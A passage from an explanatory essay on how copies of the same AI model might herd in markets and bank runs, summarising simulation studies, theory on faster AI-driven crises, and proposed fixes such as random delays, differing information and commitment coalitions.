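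Hansen and Lee also told the models how to maximize profit, which sometimes means learning from other people's trades. The models then followed others more often when doing so was profitable, though still not readily. But the study deliberately left out what happens when many traders use the same model. Copies of a model can all sell at once, even without observing each other's trades, if they interpret the same news in the same way.

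Other market experiments have produced conflicting results on how sensibly language models trade. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that the models mostly kept prices near the asset's true value, and that their final wealth varied less than that of human traders. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), the models predicted that past price movements would continue, as human investors often do, and these predictions affected the market's stability. The second study also found that changing the instructions could change this pattern, so neither result is likely to hold for every agent setup.

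### Would cautious agents join a bank run?

Bank runs are a harder test because withdrawing early protects each depositor but harms the rest. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all running the same model. The bank would survive if enough of them stayed for 12 rounds, but it had to sell assets at a discount to pay those who left. It failed in 77% of the simulations. In a similar test with eight lenders and a borrower, 83% ended in default.

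The researchers chose conditions in which failure was likely without coordination, so the results are not forecasts for real banks. The bank failed in all five attempts with four of the seven models, but never with the DeepSeek model.

None of these agents was trained to be risk-averse, and such training could make a run more likely. In the simulation, a depositor who stays to the end earns 11.4%. Suppose an agent has $1,000 in the bank and would lose all of it if the bank failed. A risk-neutral agent stays if it puts the chance of failure below about 10%. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 stays only if it puts the chance below about one in 32,000, because the extra $114 is worth almost nothing to it. With only $100 at stake, its threshold is about 6%. The preference that removes the capital channel can therefore make agents withdraw at a much lower perceived chance of failure.

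Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, expect AI to make such episodes faster. If an AI that manages a financial firm's money judges a shock to be mild, it holds on or buys, and a scare that might once have become a crisis fades. If it decides to get out, it sells as fast as it can, because the first seller gets the best price. A crisis that used to take days or weeks could then unfold in minutes or hours. They predict calmer markets most of the time and more extreme crashes. They also worry that firms will buy their data and models from the same few suppliers and so detect the same dangers at the same time.

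This argument is theoretical, and experiments only partly support it. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund. Simple algorithms that learn by trial and error, a type already common in trading, coordinated well but withdrew too often when the fund might default. After a few bad losses they stopped staying in, so they never learned that staying was usually profitable.

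Language models withdrew less, and copies with identical instructions often disagreed about what the others would do, so some withdrew and others stayed. This is evidence against treating copies as a single mind, although the disagreement mostly disappeared when each copy received its own noisy information about the fund's health.

Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported in April that the Bank's simulations would look for herding that could deepen a selloff. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden later said in a speech that AI "could amplify volatility" when markets come under strain, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

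### Can developers make agents differ, or wait?

Copies of one model probably share more blind spots than banks do, since banks have different staff, customers and portfolios. But no study here measures banks and AI agents on the same scale, and banks can be very similar in the ways that matter, holding the same investments and using much the same risk models. Developers also have more ways to make agents differ than regulators have to make banks differ.

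A developer could make copies less likely to act in unison by having each wait a random time before it reacts, or by giving them different information. Training could also help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, but that ordinary training often fails to produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

Random delays solve the problem in the computing queue, because the machines can clear the backup jobs once they are spread out. Delays would only slow the price spiral, since the banks would still have to sell $54 billion eventually, unless the delay gave new buyers time to arrive or the banks time to raise capital.

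Agents may also be able to agree to wait. Fu and colleagues let depositors form a coalition whose members couldn't withdraw without notice, which cut the bank's failure rate from 77% to 26%. Paying depositors to stay worked less well, with a failure rate of 46%, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. Early commitment mattered in both the bank and the lending tests. When more than 45% of the money was committed within three rounds, 82% of attempts succeeded, compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less.

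Someone has to enforce such agreements, because an agent that breaks the agreement early does better than one that keeps it and loses. A developer that runs all the agents for its own purposes can tell them to wait, and has a reason to, since it is worse off when they get in one another's way. That reason is weaker if the agents work for thousands of competing customers, each of whom wants to get out first. For financial markets, Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks promise in advance to intervene at a set point, so that no AI expects to profit from a deeper crash. They doubt that switching the AI off would work, because other systems may depend on it.

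A developer can't find this kind of risk by testing one agent at a time, because each agent may behave sensibly on its own. The developer would have to put many copies into the same simulated environment, add a small shock, and repeat the test with more copies each time. The Millennium Bridge barely moved with 156 people on it, so a test with a hundred people would have missed the problem.
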